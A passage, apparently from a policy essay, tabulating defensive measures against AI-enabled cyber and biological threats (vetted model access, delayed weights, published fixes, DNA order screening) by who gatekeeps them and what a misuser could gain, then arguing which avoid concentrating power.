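| Vetted access to Mythos or OpenAI's cyber models | The company, subject to its government | Use of the model, until someone notices |
| Delayed publication of weights | The developer, until it publishes | The whole model, permanently |
| Scans by a closed model | The company | A list of flaws |
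| Published fixes | Nobody | Clues to a flaw, until users install the fix |
| Screening of DNA orders | DNA suppliers | Very little |
| Verified software and cleaner air | Nobody | Almost nothing |

Verified software and cleaner air come closest to avoiding both objections, because nobody has to decide who deserves them and they give an attacker almost nothing to misuse. Published fixes also largely avoid these objections if users install them quickly. DNA screening needs gatekeepers, but a supplier that can refuse to sell certain sequences gains very little power over anyone else.

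Defenders still depend somewhat on the few companies with the best models, because those companies may offer the best protections. They would depend on them more if they rented the models. When the June order stopped Glasswing's partners from using Mythos 5, every fix they had already installed kept working.
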